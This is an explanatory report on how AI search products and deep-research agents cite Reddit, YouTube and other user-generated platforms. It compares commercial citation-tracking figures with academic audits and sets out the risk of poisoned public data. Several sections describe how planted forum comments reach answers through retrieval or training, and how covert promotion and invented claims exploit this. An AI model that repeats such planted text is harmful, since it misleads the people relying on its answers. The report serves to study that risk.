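# AI search citations to Reddit, YouTube and other user-generated platforms, and the risk of poisoned public data

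## How public posts reach an AI system's answers

An AI search system searches the web and uses a language model to write an answer, usually with links to its sources. Examples include ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary results. Deep-research agents also search the web, but they run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. Much of what these products find comes from user-generated platforms, such as Reddit, Quora, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users write the pages and can keep adding to them. Reddit is a discussion site made up of topic forums called subreddits. A newcomer to a Reddit discussion can only add comments to what others have written, while a Wikipedia contributor can rewrite the existing text.

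A post on a user-generated platform may be an honest report, a disguised advertisement, a lie or a joke. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after picking up an 11-year-old Reddit joke (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*). Whether a given post reaches an AI system's answer depends on several steps, most of which the reader can't see.

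### From question to answer

In an invented example, a member of a coffee forum writes that her Ostrel hand grinder has not jammed in two years of grinding light-roast beans. Some weeks later, a stranger asks an AI search system which grinder can handle light roasts.

*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) describes how the system answers his question, following a formal model that Aggarwal and colleagues proposed earlier. A language model first rewrites the question as several search queries, perhaps one about grinders for light roasts and another about grinders that jam. The system sends these to a search engine, keeps the top few results for each, and summarizes each result. The language model then writes the answer from the summaries and attaches links to its sentences.

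In that model's notation, the whole product is a function f(q, P) → r, where q is the question, P is whatever the system knows about the user, and r is the answer. The rewritten queries retrieve a set of sources S, and each sentence l_i of the answer has a set of citations C_i drawn from S. Ideally C_i contains at least one source, but sometimes it is empty and the reader gets a claim with no link.

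Whether a comment in a forum thread reaches the model depends heavily on how much of the page the system passes on. Some systems pass on only the snippet, the short preview that accompanies each search result, while others fetch the full page. Zhang and colleagues tested both arrangements. With snippets only, the Ostrel comment has no effect unless the search engine happens to choose it for the preview. With full pages, the comment can reach the model from far down the thread, though the system may cut off a long page before that point.

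Deep-research agents repeat this cycle many times. STORM, an open agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, generates varied queries, gathers sources and sorts them into an outline before writing. OmniThink, another open agent, reflects on what it has found and expands its search from there. No one can predict the exact queries, but the results can still overlap. OmniThink fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in one group of product comparisons.

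### Retrieved, cited and influential pages

The system in the invented case might retrieve the coffee thread but not use it. It might link to the thread beside a sentence about cleaning and never name the Ostrel. Or it might recommend the Ostrel based on the thread without linking to it. Retrieval, citation and influence are separate events, so a count of one is a poor measure of another.

Zhang and colleagues keep them apart by recording, for each run, whether the altered page came back to the agent (exposure, E), whether the report cited that page (C), and whether the report named the thing that the planted text promoted (mention, M). In their experiments no report named it without exposure, which gives

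Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E].

If a system fetched the coffee thread in 60% of runs and named the Ostrel in half of those, the grinder would appear in 30% of answers. Separating the two factors is useful because exposure depends mostly on the search engine and the queries, while the chance of a mention after exposure depends on the model that writes the answer. Mochizuki and Noguchi make the same distinction, using the terms "retrieval condition" and "generation condition". A laboratory test that gives the text directly to the model measures only Pr[M | E], not how often a live search would have found the page.

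Influence is the hardest of these to observe from outside. Researchers have used a domination score, which is the share of an answer's words that appear in sentences linking to a given page, and faithfulness scores, which measure how closely the answer matches the text it cites. Both are informative, but neither shows whether the cited text changed the answer. The model might have recommended the Ostrel anyway and attached the thread because it supported that recommendation. A cleaner test is to ask the same question several times with the text present and several times without it, since answers vary from run to run.

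Google has a commercial reason to draw a similar distinction, because one of its pilot programmes pays sites whose content has "meaningfully contributed" to an AI answer. Payment is based on the content's value instead of how often it is used, according to Digiday's *A guide to Google's AI licensing programs for publishers*. Google has not disclosed how it calculates that value, so outsiders cannot check it as a measure of influence.

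In the formal model, the system retrieves every page it cites. In actual products, a language model can produce a web address from memory or recommend a grinder because of something in its training data, without fetching any page.

### Two routes for one comment

On the retrieval route, the Ostrel comment remains on the forum and does not change the model. Once a search engine has indexed the thread, any system that queries that engine can fetch the comment and repeat it, possibly within days. If a moderator deletes the comment, or the thread drops out of the search results, the effect ends once stored copies expire. Planting text to exploit this route is called retrieval poisoning.

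The training route is slower, usually taking months from the collection of text to the release of a model. An AI company collects the forum's text in bulk, by crawling the site or under a licence, filters it, and uses it to train a new model. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, so the comment can at most slightly shift what the model tends to write about grinders. One comment among billions may have no effect, and experiments are needed to find out how many would. Deleting the comment keeps it out of later collections but does not change models already trained on it or copies of the dataset that other people hold. To correct a model, its developer would have to retrain it or alter it in some other way. Readers are also worse off because the answer has no link back to the forum. Planting text to influence a model through its training is called training-data poisoning.

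The same post can take both routes, and Reddit posts often have the chance to. On a July 2026 earnings call, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told investors that AI companies use its content for training, post-training (the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds) and grounding, and as a search index (Reddit, 2026). Grounding here means retrieving current material while the system composes an answer, so it is the same as the retrieval route.

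### Why user-generated platforms turn up so often

Public posts reach AI answers partly because of the questions people ask. A manufacturer's page is unlikely to reveal that a coffee grinder jams on light roasts, and a magazine review may not test for it. A forum thread often mentions the problem because someone bought the grinder and complained. Reddit says it holds more than 27 billion posts and comments, and for many narrow questions a thread may be among the few pages that address the point. Reddit's executives often make this argument. They have an interest in it, since the company sells advertising and data licences, but it seems right as a partial explanation.

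The sources an AI search system finds also depend on how the search engine it queries ranks pages, and Google ranked Reddit prominently for years. Visits to Reddit rose 39% between May 2023 and May 2024, helped by traffic from Google, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb cited in Realtid's *Reddit har varit kung på internet i årtionden*. In late November 2026, however, Reddit was ranking for fewer and fewer Google queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit Continues To Decline* (2026), which gives machine-translated pages as a likely cause and relays Google's statement that Reddit gets no special preference.

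Similarweb also reports that visits to Reddit fell 13% in the year to October 2026. This does not necessarily mean that AI answers use Reddit less, because people who read an AI summary may not click through to the source. Huffman complains in AdExchanger's *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that Google crawls Reddit "as hard as ever" while AI Mode, its conversational search product, sends no traffic back. Reddit's text could therefore keep appearing in AI answers while its pages lose readers. A lasting fall in ranking, however, would probably reduce retrieval as well.

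Many AI systems take in only text, so from a YouTube page they get the title, the description and sometimes a transcript of the speech. Some models can process the video itself, but a search snippet contains no footage. A system can therefore repeat a claim that appears in the description but not in the video, and it can miss a correction shown only on screen.

### The Reddit licences and who has access

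Licensing is another reason for Reddit's prominence, and the one with the least certain future. The two main agreements date from 2024, according to Fischer (2026) in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*. Google expanded its partnership with Reddit, reportedly for $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed a similar deal later that year. Reddit's revenue outside advertising, which includes data licensing, was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about 5% of the total. If the reported Google figure still holds, that deal brings in $15 million a quarter, nearly a third of the non-advertising revenue.

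Whether the Google agreement will continue is unclear. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Reddit's executives had discussed whether renewal was in the company's long-term interest. IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping* repeats that report and cites CNBC as saying that the agreement was close to expiring and the two companies were negotiating. Later that month, an analyst asked Huffman whether he could imagine not licensing data to Google and OpenAI the following year. He replied that "the range of outcomes is wide". He also described training, ordinary search links and AI Overviews as independent decisions, which suggests that Reddit could in principle close one route and leave another open. Engadget's *Reddit will force users to log in* reports that by the end of October he was speaking of "active discussions" with Google. A month later Search Engine Roundtable still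 treated renewal as an open question.

Reddit bars ordinary crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, unless their operator has an agreement with it. It does this partly through robots.txt, a file of instructions that a crawler can ignore, and it has gone to court over what it regards as evasion. The Straits Times' *Reddit search traffic slumps, will push visitor sign-ins to curb AI scraping* names the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity as defendants, along with three data-scraping firms. Reddit accuses Perplexity and three other companies of taking its content from Google's search results, according to Cybernews' *Reddit CEO shares major platform updates in new shareholder letter*. These are allegations, but the method they describe shows how Reddit's text can get into a product without a licence. If Google may index a thread, the thread's words appear in Google's results, where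 another company can collect them.

The licences probably explain only part of Reddit's prominence. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry analysis that ranks Reddit as the most-cited domain across ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews and Perplexity. If that ranking holds for Perplexity alone, Perplexity cites Reddit heavily even though Reddit is suing it.

On 29 October 2026 Reddit announced that it would move towards limiting most of its content to logged-in users, starting with tests outside the United States. One aim is to curb scraping, which Reddit told Fischer mostly takes place on pages that anyone can read without an account. People who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the linked post, though Reddit has not decided where the login prompt will appear. The change should make bulk collection harder for companies without a contract, but it does much less to prevent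 planted text. It restricts reading, while commenting already required an account, and anyone willing to open one can still post about the Ostrel.

### Generative engine optimization

Businesses noticed early that AI answers could send them customers. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing or placing content so that AI search systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or repeat it. It is named after search engine optimization, the older practice of getting pages to rank well in search results. Zhang and colleagues quote a figure of more than $80 billion a year for what companies spend on search engine optimization.

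Aggarwal and colleagues were the first to formalize GEO. They treated it as an optimization problem in which the goal is to find changes to a retrieved page's text and structure that increase its visibility in the answer. They found that presentation, such as tone and supporting references, could affect whether a source appeared. Mochizuki and Noguchi take this as theoretical evidence that AI search systems are open to poisoning. That seems fair for the generation condition, since a model that responds to presentation can do so whether the page is true or false. The result is less relevant to the retrieval condition, because the experiment starts with a page that has already been retrieved. Marketers say that GEO raises their clients' profits, but Zhang and colleagues describe the reports behind this claim as anecdotal.

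GEO can be honest. The maker of the Ostrel can publish a clear page under its own name on how the grinder handles light roasts and hope that AI systems cite it, which helps readers if the page is accurate. The maker can also pay someone to pose as an ordinary customer and praise the grinder on the forum. This is covert promotion, and it deceives readers about who is speaking even when the praise is true. Inventing a safety defect in a competitor's grinder, or making up a grinder that does not exist, is deliberate falsehood, no matter who signs the post. An honest customer and a paid agent could post the same sentence about the Ostrel, and a model that receives only that sentence has little evidence of which one wrote it. For the same reason, counting how often AI answers repeat forum posts does not measure how often someone has manipulated them.

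## What commercial tracking data say about citations to Reddit, YouTube and Quora

Most published counts of the links in AI answers come from firms that sell GEO services. These firms write a list of prompts, send them repeatedly to ChatGPT, Perplexity and similar products, and save the answers. They then extract the links and group them by domain, so every Reddit thread counts towards reddit.com. Clients pay to learn how often the answers mention their brand, and the firms publish totals from all the saved answers partly as advertising.

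Meltwater's *AI search visibility report* (2026) covers 12.7 million answers and 88.6 million citations, collected by running about 120,000 prompts on eight products in October 2026. Promptwatch, another tracking firm, says in *How Did AI Search Engines Use Reddit in January 2026?* (2026) that it collects answers from the interfaces ordinary users see. The same page offers to track a client's visibility on Reddit. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, describes Promptwatch's reports as content marketing that still seems to give credible hints about unannounced changes to AI products. It is fair to treat the whole industry this way. These firms gain if marketers believe that AI citations matter and change often, but they have less reason to favour one site over another, except when they have partnerships. Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, worked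 with LinkedIn on a March 2026 study in which LinkedIn came second, as PPC Land (2026) reports.

### Shares of citations and shares of answers

Tracking firms use two main measures, which news reports often confuse. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) defines both. Citation share is the fraction of all citations in the sample that go to a site. Citation prevalence is the fraction of answers that cite the site at least once. If 100 answers contain five citations each, and 20 of those answers cite Reddit once, Reddit has a citation share of 20/500, or 4%, and a prevalence of 20%.

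Real conversations show a similar gap. Profound, a firm that sells AI-visibility tracking, analysed about 730,000 conversations from October to December 2025 in which English-speaking ChatGPT users in the United States received at least one citation. Reddit supplied 3% of the citations but appeared in 13% of the conversations. Wikipedia supplied 5% and appeared in 18%. About 18% of all ChatGPT conversations triggered a web search, so Reddit links appeared in roughly 2% of all conversations. Someone could make Reddit look important or unimportant by choosing which of these three accurate figures to quote.

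A more serious confusion arose from an earlier Profound study. In June 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Mostly Source Wikipedia; Google AI Overviews Mostly Source Reddit* (2025) put Wikipedia at 47.9% on ChatGPT and Reddit at 46.7% on Perplexity, with no mention that these were shares of the ten most-cited sites only. An updated version, Profound (2025), gives both denominators for 680 million citations collected between August 2024 and June 2025. Wikipedia received 7.8% of all ChatGPT citations. The ten most-cited sites together received 16.3%, and

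7.8 / 16.3 = 47.9%.

Both percentages describe the same links, but the larger one excludes the 83.7% of ChatGPT's citations that went to sites outside the top ten.

The top-ten figures also distort comparisons between products. Reddit gets 21.0% of top-ten citations in AI Overviews and 11.3% in ChatGPT, so Google's product appears to rely on Reddit almost twice as heavily. Reddit's shares of all citations are much closer, at 2.2% in AI Overviews and 1.8% in ChatGPT. The top-ten figures exaggerate the difference because the top ten sites receive a smaller share of all citations in AI Overviews, about 10%, than in ChatGPT.

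Goodie AI, another visibility firm, analyzed 6.1 million citations. EMARKETER's *YouTube overtakes Reddit as top cited source in AI answers* reports that YouTube's share of social-media citations in this analysis rose from 18.9% in August 2025 to 39.2% in December, while Reddit's fell from 44.2% to 20.3%. *YouTube Overtakes Reddit in AI Citations* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, misreported the 39.2% as YouTube's share of "all citations". It also wrongly credited the study to the magazine *Adweek* and dated the starting figure to 2024.

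YouTube's 39.2% share in Goodie's sample counts only social-media citations, so reading it as a share of all AI citations would greatly overstate it. Tinuiti, an advertising agency, found that social media supplied about 9% of AI citations in January 2026. If that applied to Goodie's sample, YouTube would account for about 3.5% of all citations. This conversion is rough because the two firms used different prompts and products.

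Reddit's share of social-media citations fell from 44.2% in August to 20.3% in December, but Goodie AI notes that the number of Reddit citations rose in November and December. To illustrate with invented totals, if all social-media citations grew from 1,000 in August to 2,500 in December, Reddit's would rise from 442 to about 508.

### Different prompts and different products

Several firms published counts for late 2025 and early 2026, and they disagree about which site was cited most. Tubefilter's *AI is now citing YouTube more often than Reddit* (2026) reports that Bluefish, an AI marketing firm, found information from YouTube in 16% of AI answers and from Reddit in 10% over the six months to January 2026. Goodie also ranked YouTube above Reddit for December.

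Tinuiti, by contrast, found that Reddit's citation share grew by at least 73% from October 2025 to January 2026. It worked with Profound to track commercial prompts in nine industries on seven products. MediaPost's *Reddit Emerges As Highly Cited Source In AI Engine Citations* (2026) reports that YouTube gained on Reddit in November but that the trend reversed in December.

Tinuiti's averaging method probably explains part of the disagreement, because it gave each product equal weight regardless of how many people use it. Reddit supplied about 24% of Perplexity's citations in January, which alone adds 3.4 percentage points to Reddit's average across seven products. A firm that gave Perplexity less weight could find Reddit behind YouTube in the same month.

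Tinuiti's figures for Google's products show that a site's share of social-media citations can be a poor guide to its share of all citations. Reddit supplied 44% of the social-media citations in AI Overviews and 5% of those in Gemini, Google's chatbot. A Tinuiti executive, writing in Search Engine Land's *AI citation data shows there is no universal top source for brands* (2026), calls this nearly a ninefold difference in Reddit's influence. But social media made up 13% of all AI Overview citations and only about 3% of Gemini's. Multiplying the shares gives Reddit about 5.7% of all citations in AI Overviews and 0.15% in Gemini, a difference of nearly fortyfold. YouTube had a larger share of social-media citations in Gemini (29%) than in AI Overviews (21%), but a smaller share of all citations (0.7%, compared with about 2.7% in AI Overviews).

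Rankings also depend on the choice of prompts. Semrush ran 325,000 prompts on ChatGPT search, Google AI Mode and Perplexity in January and February 2026, and found that Reddit was cited most, followed by LinkedIn. The prompts included professional topics relevant to LinkedIn, according to the method note in EMARKETER's *Reddit Is the Top Cited Domain Across ChatGPT Search, Google AI Mode* (2026), and this may have helped LinkedIn reach second place. In May, Meltwater's *LinkedIn is the #2 most-cited source in AI answers* (2026) also ranked LinkedIn second, behind YouTube, using citations from business topics. When Meltwater used a much broader set of prompts in October, the top three were YouTube, Reddit and Facebook. LinkedIn's citations on Perplexity also fell by about 99% that month, so the change in prompts may not be the only reason LinkedIn left the top three.

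Retail questions produce some of the highest shares. GrowByData, which sells search monitoring to retailers and brands, counted 5,399,894 AI Overview citations in the United States between April and June 2026. Balami (2026), in *Reddit gets 7% of retail AI Overview citations*, reports that YouTube received 13.81% of them, Reddit 7.06% and Quora 1.13%. Reddit's share ranged from 12.46% for musical instruments to 1.94% for flowers. Balami suggests that people buying an instrument want other buyers' opinions. This seems plausible, but the data don't test it. He acknowledges that the sample covers one quarter and GrowByData's own keywords, so it doesn't show a trend or cover all retail searches.

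Tracking firms publish much less about Quora. In Profound's older data, Quora had 1.5% of AI Overview citations, close behind YouTube's 1.9%, and was outside the ten most-cited sites on ChatGPT and Perplexity. The retail figure of 1.13% is lower, but the difference could be due entirely to the keywords used. These data support little more than that AI Overviews cite Quora regularly, but less often than YouTube or Reddit.

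| Count | Period | Product | Denominator | YouTube | Reddit | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profound | Aug 2024–June 2025 | AI Overviews | All citations | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Profound | Aug 2024–June 2025 | Perplexity | All citations | 2.0% | 6.6% | Outside top ten |
| Goodie, in EMARKETER | Dec 2025 | Several combined | Social-media citations | 39.2% | 20.3% | Not given |
| Bluefish, in Tubefilter | Six months to Jan 2026 | Several combined | Answers | 16% | 10% | Not given |
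| Tinuiti, in MediaPost | Jan 2026 | Perplexity | All citations | 3% | About 24% | Not given |
| Balami | Apr–June 2026 | AI Overviews, US retail | All citations | 13.81% | 7.06% | 1.13% |

Even counts of one product over the same weeks can differ widely. jc-aiwiki (2026), a summary of a Similarweb study, puts Reddit at 11.97% of ChatGPT citations in January and February 2026, while Tinuiti's figure for January was just above 5%. Academic audits of OpenAI models have recorded counts near zero. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is closest to what ordinary users saw.

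### ChatGPT's two falls in Reddit citations

ChatGPT's citations to Reddit rose, then fell sharply, in the summer of 2025. Profound found that they had risen 87% since 23 July, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT referral traffic to websites drops by 52% in one month*. Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) tracked more than 230,000 prompts for 13 weeks and found that ChatGPT cited Reddit in close to 60% of responses in early August and about 10% by mid-September. Wikipedia's share fell from roughly 55% to below 20%. Reddit's citations were steadier on AI Mode and Perplexity.

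Many search marketers blamed the drop in ChatGPT's Reddit citations on a change at Google. Around 11 September, Google removed a setting that let software request 100 search results at once, and ChatGPT might have been finding Reddit threads deep in those lists. Sergei Rogulin of Semrush doubts that this was the main cause. He points out that only about 34% of Reddit's Google rankings were in positions 21 to 100, while ChatGPT's Reddit citations fell by more than 80%. His figure leaves out positions 11 to 20, which the change may also have affected, but the gap is still large. He thinks OpenAI deliberately reduced its dependence on a few sites and that this made ChatGPT harder to manipulate. Semrush's data cannot confirm either claim because they record links, not OpenAI's reasons or how ChatGPT responds to planted text.

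Citations to Reddit partly recovered, then fell again in August 2026. Reddit averaged 3.83% of ChatGPT search citations from 18 July to 7 August, according to Promptwatch data reported in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*. Its share was below 1% by 14 August and averaged 0.52% through 17 August, a fall of 86.4%. Over the same period, citations to Reddit fell 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode.

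Promptwatch's co-founder, Klaas Foppen, thought a change in how ChatGPT selects sources was the obvious explanation, but he warned that "a data-collection issue cannot be ruled out". The smaller falls at Google don't rule one out either, because a fault in how Promptwatch collected ChatGPT answers might not have affected its Google data. In February 2026, Profound (2026) corrected an analysis of ChatGPT's social-media citations because of a similar fault, in which a filter meant to remove personal information removed too much.

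OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT searches at about the same time. From 8 August, ChatGPT directed about 16% to 17% of its background searches at a single named website instead of the open web. Southern (2026), in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*, published by Search Engine Journal, reports that Reddit's share slipped from the high 3% range to the mid 2% range that day. It collapsed six days later, when the proportion of single-site searches had already been stable for days. The new searches may have contributed to the first drop, but the larger one needs another explanation.

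Reddit told Axios that the decline had "no meaningful impact" on its business, because AI products account for little of its traffic. The statement did not dispute the citation count. A year earlier, in October 2025, Reddit's shares fell sharply amid worries about user growth and Promptwatch data showing the earlier drop in citations.

### Readings from September 2026 onwards

Other firms' data make it unlikely that a data-collection fault caused the August fall. Caspari (2026), in *Reddit & AI Visibility und die aktuelle Bedeutung für Marken & Händler*, calls Promptwatch's announcement a publicity coup but says that competing trackers later confirmed the trend. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, provides the clearest confirmation. It found Reddit in 19.1% of ChatGPT's answers in the United States in March 2026 and 2.3% in September, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's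 Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*. Wikipedia's share fell from 14.1% to 2.9%.

Ahrefs measured prevalence, so its percentages are not directly comparable with Promptwatch's. Its prompt list grew between March and September, which could have changed the results even if ChatGPT had not changed. To check, Ahrefs compared results for about 25,000 prompts that were among its highest-volume in both months. In this subset, every site on its chart of gains and losses moved in the same direction as in the full sample. This is good evidence of the direction of those changes but weaker evidence of their exact size.

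ChatGPT already rarely cited YouTube in March, when it did so in about one answer in 370, and by September the rate had fallen to about one in 500, according to Infobae's *Un análisis revela que ChatGPT cita cada vez menos a Reddit* (2026). ChatGPT increasingly linked to official and scientific sources instead. PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, rose from 64th to fourth place among the sites ChatGPT cited most.

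In October 2026 Meltwater found that Reddit made up about 0.4% of ChatGPT's citations, so the August fall had lasted at least two months. The sites ChatGPT cited most in Meltwater's data were the US National Institutes of Health, whose total includes PubMed, and the Food and Drug Administration. This matches the shift that Ahrefs found with different prompts.

The pattern differed on other products. Reddit's share stayed around 3% in both AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Claude did not cite Reddit in the tracked prompts. Around 6 October, Perplexity cut its source lists from about 24 links to a maximum of 10, and Reddit's share of the remaining links rose. Reddit's share on Perplexity had already varied widely, from 20% or more at times in January and February to 5% in April, according to *YouTube Ascendant on Google's LLMs* (Robinson, 2026).

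Gemini also reduced the number of links per answer, from about 9.8 to 3.7 on 15 October. Its total citations fell 66% from the first half of October to the second, while its Reddit citations fell 88%. The drop in Reddit citations therefore reflects both shorter source lists and a shift away from Reddit. Reddit's share of Gemini's citations fell from 4.0% on 1 October to 1.1% on 31 October.

Across all eight products, Reddit's share fell slightly during October, from 1.43% to 1.32%. The opposite movements on Gemini and Perplexity are not visible in that combined figure, which also depends on how many answers Meltwater collected from each product. Its Copilot sample grew from 253,501 answers in the first half of the month to 1,049,611 in the second, giving Copilot's citations more weight in the total. AI Overviews produced 64% of YouTube's citations, so YouTube's first place in the combined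 ranking mainly reflects one Google product. There is no reason to suppose that Meltwater's mix of answers matches the way people use AI search.

### Sampling error

AI products often cite different sources when someone asks the same question twice. Sielinski, who works at the firm IQRush, measured how much this matters. He had ChatGPT generate 200 questions on each of three subjects (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins). He sent them to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini once a day for nine days in February 2026. In March he also sent the running-gear questions 25 times at ten-minute intervals, too short a period for most web pages to change.

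He compared the sites cited in two answers to the same question by dividing the number of sites they shared by the number of distinct sites across both. A score of 1 means identical lists and 0 means no overlap. The median was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity. Identical lists were rare on all three products. A tracking firm that asks each question once therefore records only one of many lists the product could have given.

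Sielinski estimated the resulting uncertainty with the bootstrap method. A computer draws 200 answers at random from a set of 200, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the citation share, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In one SearchGPT sample about running gear, Tom's Guide had a share of 9.5%, with an interval of 5.5% to 12.5%, and Runner's World had a share of 6.0%, with an interval of 4.0% to 8.0%.

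Sielinski concludes that the sample cannot show which site was ahead. Overlapping intervals are only a rough test of a difference, but a closer calculation supports him. The gap was 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2 points implied by the interval widths, so it narrowly misses the usual 95% threshold. Tom's Guide's lead was probably real, because it remained the most-cited site throughout his repeated samples in March, but 200 answers were too few to establish it.

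Under ideal conditions, the width of a 95% interval for a proportion p from n answers is

3.92 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a share of 8%, the 95% confidence interval is 7.5 percentage points wide with a sample of 200 and 0.75 points wide with a sample of 20,000. Intervals from real samples are somewhat wider, because answers to similar questions resemble each other. To get an interval no wider than five points, Sielinski needed about 40 to 50 questions on Gemini, about 100 on Perplexity and at least 150 on SearchGPT.

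Random variation therefore matters most in small studies. The public-relations firm 5WPR (2026) asked 24 questions three times each on four products and added Google's AI Overviews. The National Institutes of Health appeared in 25 of 275 answers and *Forbes* in 24, and the firm correctly states that neither is clearly ahead. Chance has very little effect on Reddit's 7.06% in GrowByData's sample of 5.4 million citations, and random variation cannot plausibly explain an 86% fall in a sample of millions of answers.

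Large samples do not remove other errors. If a firm asks mainly shopping questions, asking more of them makes its estimates more precise only for shopping questions. The AI search products also change from day to day. On Gemini, *National Geographic* had 3.2% of the bird-feeder citations on the first day of Sielinski's study, with an interval of 2.4% to 4.2%, and almost none on the next eight days. That interval was calculated from one day's answers, so it did not account for changes between days.

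### A count from outside the industry

Pew Research Center, which does not sell a visibility service, counted sources for searches that people had actually made. Its *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025. In April, researchers repeated 68,879 of the participants' Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. They collected the standard results and up to three source links from each summary.

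Pew found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the sources in Google's AI summaries and 17% of those in its standard results. Reddit accounted for about 5% of the links in each, according to the technology news site The Decoder. These findings confirm that the three sites are among Google's leading sources for ordinary searches as well as for marketers' prompts. They also suggest that the AI summaries did not rely on these sites more than the standard results did, at least in spring 2025.

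GrowByData found that Reddit had 7.92% of AI Overview citations and 0.90% of ordinary results for clothing searches in 2026. This is very different from Pew's finding but does not contradict it, because clothing searches are a narrow group in which shops may displace forum threads from the ordinary results. A comparison across all searches can miss such large differences within one subject.

Pew's percentage is also well above the 4.7% of AI Overview citations that Profound counted for Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together in an overlapping period. Different questions probably account for much of the gap. Pew's limit of three links per summary may also contribute, since 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources and Google might place well-known sites near the top. Neither figure can be used to correct the other.

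### From citations to influence

Tracking data are more reliable for the order of sites and the direction of change within one product than for exact percentages. Several firms using different prompts agree that ChatGPT cited Reddit much less in autumn 2026 than in the spring, and that YouTube became the leading site in AI Overviews. Robinson found YouTube ahead of Reddit, Wikipedia, Facebook and LinkedIn in April, GrowByData ranked it above Reddit for retail from April to June, and Meltwater ranked it first in October.

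A citation does not show that a source influenced the answer, as Robinson, who writes for the GEO firm Evertune, warns about his own firm's counts. Balami nevertheless infers influence from citations in AI Overviews. Only 292 of Reddit's 45,200 citations for clothing were visible without scrolling, but he argues that the threads still contributed to the text at the top. He may be right, but GrowByData did not compare answers with and without the threads.

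In a worldwide Ahrefs sample from August and September 2026, reddit.com was the ninth most common target of ChatGPT's single-site searches. ChatGPT was still searching Reddit during the months when it seldom linked to the site.

In the same sample, only 14.4% of free, logged-out ChatGPT answers used a web search. The rest depended mainly on the model's training. Suganthan points out in *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* that Promptwatch's August chart does not show what ChatGPT had already learned from Reddit or which brands it would recommend.

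Citation shares are an equally poor guide to the risk from a particular planted comment. Profound found that 99% of ChatGPT's Reddit citations went to individual discussion threads. A domain-wide share of 0.4% combines threads that ChatGPT never cites with threads it may cite almost every time someone asks a particular narrow question. Anyone trying to influence the answer to that question needs to plant a comment only in the relevant thread, however rarely ChatGPT cites the rest of Reddit.

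## What academic audits find when they query AI search systems

Academic researchers count links too, but they usually publish their questions and methods, so readers can tell what a percentage measures. Most of them use an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model without going through the app or website ordinary users see. Audits in 2025 and 2026 consistently found that Google's models cited user-generated pages more often than OpenAI's did. Most also found that OpenAI's models cited these pages less often than tracking firms reported for ChatGPT.

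### The content-injection barrier in political answers

Mochizuki and Noguchi rate each cited site by its content-injection barrier, which is how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. In May 2026 they collected 3,861 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search on. Each question asked for one political party's position on a subject such as economic regulation. They combined 33 question templates with 13 parties (five American, eight Japanese) and three invented users, who differed in political knowledge and ideology.

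Low-barrier sites, which include social platforms and personal websites, let users or owners publish freely. Medium-barrier sites belong to news organizations and companies, which have editors but may have a slant or an interest. High-barrier sites belong to universities and governments. Party websites fall into two separate categories. They are primary sources if they belong to the party in the question and opponent sources if they belong to a rival. Two AI models sorted the sites using their addresses and registration records, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

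Low-barrier sites made up at most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations in both the United States and Japan. For Gemini, the share was 12.9% in the United States and 17.2% in Japan. Claude's share was smaller than Gemini's in both countries. It was at most 9.2% in Japan, where primary and medium-barrier sites supplied 90.8% of Claude's citations. The invented users' politics made almost no difference to any model's mix of sources.

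These shares describe types of publisher, and only roughly. A personal blog and a closely moderated subreddit both count as low-barrier, while a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper both count as academic. The rating also doesn't reflect whether a person or a language model wrote the page. Mochizuki and Noguchi say they did not design the framework to measure how often poisoning succeeds, so Gemini's 17.2% is not the chance that a planted post would change an answer. Three of the paper's four authors are affiliated with QueryLift, a company in Tokyo, so this is not purely academic work.

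The paper concludes that ruling parties are more exposed to poisoning than opposition parties because answers about them cite fewer primary sources, but this seems too strong. The Republican Party is the only ruling party in the American data. GPT-5 took 10.3% of its citations about the Republicans from the party's own sites, compared with 86.8% for the opposition parties. But another 21.8% came from medium-barrier sites, and nearly all the rest came from government, academic or rival-party sites. GPT-5's answers about the ruling party therefore relied less on official party pages without making it easier for forum posts to enter those answers.

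An earlier study by much the same team, *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), found higher shares. The team put 280 questions about 14 parties to three models five times each on 4 September 2025, for a total of 4,200 answers. Low-barrier sites received 30.9% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's American citations, 19.9% of its Japanese citations and 7.2% of GPT-5's Japanese citations. The paper's summary puts the share at about 30%. That fits Gemini's American answers but not GPT-5's, where subtracting the other categories leaves at most 7.9% for low-barrier sites.

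Both studies also tested how closely the answers followed the cited pages. Software converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar every sentence of the answer was to every sentence of the page, from −1 to 1. Each page received its highest score. In the 2025 study, low-barrier pages were common among the low scores and scarce among the high ones. The 2026 study found the same pattern except in Claude's American answers.

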